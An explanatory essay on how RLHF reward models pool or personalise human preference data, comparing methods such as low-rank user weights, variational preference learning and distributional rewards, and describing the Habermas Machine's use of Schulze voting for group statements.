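Chatbot developers collect the same kind of answers as the food charity did, but they usually fit one model to all of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Fitting it means maximising the sum of

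log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again, with a neural network in place of β·x.

The formula has no term for who gave the answer, so this is the pooled design. Under balanced conditions, it ranks responses by Borda count. It still seems to be the default. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes standard RLHF as assuming that everyone has the same preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent work on interpreting reward models also looks at models with one score for everybody. Both groups study alternatives, so they have some reason to stress the contrast. Companies also publish little about how they combine their annotators' answers.

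When several annotators judge the same pair, developers may also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, as Dong and colleagues note. This can change the voting rule. If the data record only the majority's choice, an option's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats, so a balanced fit with free scores ranks options by Copeland instead of Borda. In the 55/45 example, the winner would change from b to a. The change requires majorities that reflect the whole population. With three random annotators per pair, a would win about 57% of the majority votes against b, and b would still come first. It would take about 19 annotators per pair for a to overtake b.

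### How many answers does each annotator give?

Public datasets tend to have either many people or many answers per person.

| Dataset | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Median of 15 in the test data |
| Community Alignment | 15,000 people in five countries | Median of 225 in a sample of 200 active users |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 annotators with at least 50 answers each | About 3,750 |

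PRISM participants talked to chatbots about value-laden topics and rated the responses. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports 1,287 participants with an average of six conversations each, after dropping the least active. The Community Alignment figure overstates how much data the dataset has per user, because Eldagla and colleagues kept only English-language users with at least 50 usable comparisons. The Reddit annotators, who chose between summaries of posts, gave enough answers for separate models, but there were very few annotators.

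A reward model for one person typically needs thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). The typical PRISM participant, like the average Moral Machine voter, therefore provides too few comparisons to train a separate model. Most alternatives to pooling address this by sharing data between people.

### A few weights per person

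Shenfeld and colleagues train one network to give each response several base scores. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and only the weights differ between users. This is a neural version of a low-rank model. On PRISM prompts, using more than six base scores helped little.

To learn the base scores, Shenfeld and colleagues arranged the answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They used a standard matrix method to find the main patterns in the table, then refined them with maximum likelihood. This approach requires different people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM participants didn't do, so the researchers had language models simulate the missing answers.

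Adding a new user is much easier because the base scores are already fixed, so estimating her weights is an ordinary logistic regression with no suboptimal local maxima. The software can also choose which questions to ask her by finding pairs of responses for which plausible sets of weights give the most conflicting predictions. In experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

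Like the linear low-rank models, this structure would let a vote run with little computation, because the network has to process each response only once, however many voters there are.

LoRe, a similar method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025, requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to one, so with a single pattern it can't represent two people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights. Their method also partially pools users by splitting each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. On synthetic users with conflicting tastes, it predicted 89% of choices correctly using one pattern, while LoRe did no better than chance.

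### A learned description of the user

Another approach gives the reward model a description of the user as an extra input. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder compresses some of a person's comparisons into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes along with the response. The model doesn't need to be refitted for a new user, because the encoder can process her comparisons.

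Later methods changed how the description is made and used. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several of them. Group preference optimisation, for example, trains a model across many users so that it can adapt to a new user from a few examples in its input. SynthesizeMe turns a person's comparisons into a written persona, then prompts a language model to judge responses from that persona's point of view.

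Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method against variational preference learning on simulated users. After five answers, the two methods performed about equally: their responses beat those of the original model 77% and 78% of the time. After 20 answers, Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 85%, while variational preference learning had stopped improving at 80%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that adding a user profile improves some reward models but not others, depending on the underlying language model.

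### Separate models for groups

A designer can also fit a few reward models, one for each broad type of preference. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a mixture of reward models and then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. A designer could keep the mixture to model disagreement but choose a different rule for resolving it.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for groups without knowing who belongs to them. They start with many random candidate models and put the recorded comparisons in random order. They discard the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on until one is left, skipping any comparison that every remaining candidate gets wrong. They repeat this with new random orders to select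 a varied set of models, which they alter slightly and filter again.

Because each order prioritises different comparisons, a candidate that suits a minority can survive even if it fails most of the others. But the supporting theorem assumes that people answer without noise, which is unrealistic. The method also can't overcome the limits of anonymous data. In the earlier example of a population split between weights β and −β, the answers fit the right pair of models no better than any other opposed pair.

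### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the pooled data but have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. In the simplest version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). The probability that an annotator prefers a to b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

A wide distribution warns the developer that something missing from the data affects how people judge that response.

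One test of the method used a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The combined data did not show which instruction each annotator had followed. The responses explained 53% of the variation in scores in the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two sets of judgments without that information.

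The developer can then act cautiously by scoring each response at the bottom 1% of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. With cautious scoring, the new model did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. The improvement depended on the cautious scoring, because with average scores the same model rated the harmful response higher 32% of the time. The experiment is encouraging, but the annotators disagreed because they had different instructions, which may be easier to detect than different values.

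A distribution of scores for each response doesn't show which scores came from the same person. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues explain why this matters when decisions come in sequence. Suppose half the users value outcomes A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. Choosing A and then B benefits only the first half, while choosing B and then C benefits both. Because all three outcomes have the same distribution of scores, a model that stores only the distributions can't be used to distinguish the fair sequence from the unfair one.

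Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues add that this isn't a problem when a language model gives a single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own distribution. They are right about risk, but a vote between two responses depends on how each person scores both. Suppose three people give response a scores of 1, 2 and 3. If they give response b scores of 2, 3 and 1, b wins by two votes to one. If they give b scores of 3, 1 and 2, a wins by two to one. Each response has the same distribution of scores in both cases. The formula above adds the two variances as if the scores for a and b came from unrelated people.

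### What the comparisons found

Dong and colleagues compared pooled, individual and several kinds of user-conditioned models, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, on three datasets. In one, simulated users had deliberately opposed tastes. In another, eight existing reward models served as the users. The third contained real answers from the five most prolific Reddit TL;DR annotators.

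Individual models did well on the two simulated datasets. A method that learned a vector for each user did slightly better, by up to 6%, because it could also learn from other users' answers. The advantage of individual models over the pooled model was especially clear for one simulated user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The individual model captured that user's preferences, the vector method captured them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them.

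Almost all the methods performed about equally well on the real annotators' answers. These annotators agreed with the majority on 81–87% of comparisons, so individual models could add little. Dong and colleagues think people are probably no more than 90% consistent with themselves. If so, even perfect individual models could beat a perfect majority model by only 3 to 9 percentage points.

They also tested adaptation to new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each, with the reward models standing in for people. Group preference optimisation performed almost as well as individual models trained on the full dataset. Giving each new user the model of the most similar existing user worked barely better than pooling.

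Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar advantage with simulated users. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, their method predicted preferences 10–15% better than a pooled model on a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones. A separate model for each user did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match their method.

They then recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. Each volunteer's first 15 answers set their weights, and the other 15 tested them. Volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This shows that the method can please real people, but not that it needs separate weights to do so. If most volunteers liked the same changes in style, they might have preferred responses from a single model of their shared taste just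 as often.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether modeling each person's deviation from the shared model improves predictions of real people's answers. They fitted their model, then set every personal deviation to zero. On the Community Alignment dataset, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shared part of the model accounted for its entire improvement over the public reward model they started from. Removing the penalty on personal deviations didn't help, nor did keeping only users with at least 200 comparisons.

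They also adapted the model to 60 people whose answers it had not seen.

| Comparisons from each new user | Original reward model | Shared part only | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the user never helped, and with few answers it seemed to make predictions slightly worse.

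Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal preferences by adding artificial ones to the PRISM data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This was enough data to find strong, simple disagreements. The method could still have missed weaker ones, or preferences that don't appear as a direction in the language model's internal representation of a response. Even among synthetic users, it matched only about half to their own preferences.

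Eldagla and colleagues also found a serious bug when they tried to reproduce earlier results. The published code for LoRe stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore score about 98% by detecting the punctuation. Once they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. LoRe's original authors told them that the bug had affected the published LoRe figures.

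The strongest evidence for individual models comes from simulated users, who are perfectly consistent and often designed to disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also tests adaptation on reward models in place of people. Real users may differ less about chatbot responses than researchers expected, or current methods may miss the differences.

Either explanation would be a problem for a vote among such models. When personal deviations are close to zero, every voter's model makes nearly the same choices as the shared model. The predicted vote would look almost unanimous even if a third of the people disagreed, and the choice of voting rule would hardly matter.

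### One response each, or one for everyone?

Most of these methods aim to give each user a different response. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, the chatbot can satisfy both without a vote. It uses each person's model only to choose responses for that person.

Other decisions have to be the same for everyone. A company may need one rule about which dangerous requests its chatbot refuses, and a group that issues a joint statement needs one text. Perfect models of every individual wouldn't settle these cases, because different voting rules can still produce different results, as they did in the 19-voter example.

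Researchers often discuss personalisation and aggregation together, as in Park and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Dong and colleagues suggest that personalisation could democratise the choice of what language models should aim for. It gives users more say over their own chatbots, but not over anyone else's. That limit could matter, because tailoring reward models to simulated users in Dong and colleagues' experiments reduced performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

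The aims also call for different tests. Accuracy on each person's held-out answers is a sensible measure for personalisation. For a collective decision, the designer needs to know how often the predicted vote picks the same winner as a real vote. That rate depends partly on whether the models' errors are independent.

### A vote on what to say

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for the collective case. Their Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group write a statement that its members can endorse. The groups usually had about five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the UK voting age to 16. It works as follows:

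1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write and select a revised version. When the system shows participants several candidates, they rank the candidates themselves, and the system applies the same voting rule to those rankings to choose one.

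The reward model is a single network trained on many people's answers, but it reads a participant's opinion before predicting her ranking. The system therefore pools data during training but predicts each voter's ranking separately when it makes a decision. A new participant doesn't have to answer any comparison questions first. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* gives 32 candidates as an example. With that many, a five-person vote requires only 160 predictions.

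The voting rule is the Schulze method, which is majority-consistent. When the pairwise majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of statements in which each statement beats the next. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and statement x ranks above z if the strongest chain from x to z is stronger than the strongest chain from z to x.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that near-copies of a statement couldn't distort, which is a real risk when a language model writes the candidates. Suppose three people prefer statement P to Q and two prefer Q to P. If the language model then adds Q′, a slightly worse version of Q, the majority ranks them P, Q, Q′ and the minority ranks them Q, Q′, P. Borda gives P 6 points and Q 7, so the copy makes Q win. The Schulze method still picks P. Under plurality, a near-copy can instead hurt a popular statement by splitting its support.

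A pooled reward model wouldn't have this problem when choosing between candidate statements, because it scores each statement independently of the others. But it would give a statement the same score for every group unless it also took the group's opinions as input.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time.

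*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the simulated election, which includes both the reward model and the vote, contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The experiments tested the system without the personalised reward model or the extra training of the language model that writes the statements, so they don't show how much the Schulze method improves on averaging the predicted scores.

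An earlier version of the system used such averages. Bakker and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of combining predicted ratings, from weighting everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that these methods have to compare how strongly different people feel, and that participants could gain influence by exaggerating.

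The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. A voting rule can't fully correct these errors, and a small group has few other votes to offset them. If each predicted vote had an independent 80% chance of being right, the predicted winner of a 3–2 vote between two statements would be wrong about 35% of the time. Asking participants to rank the final few statements themselves is therefore an important safeguard, and it takes a group of five only a few minutes.
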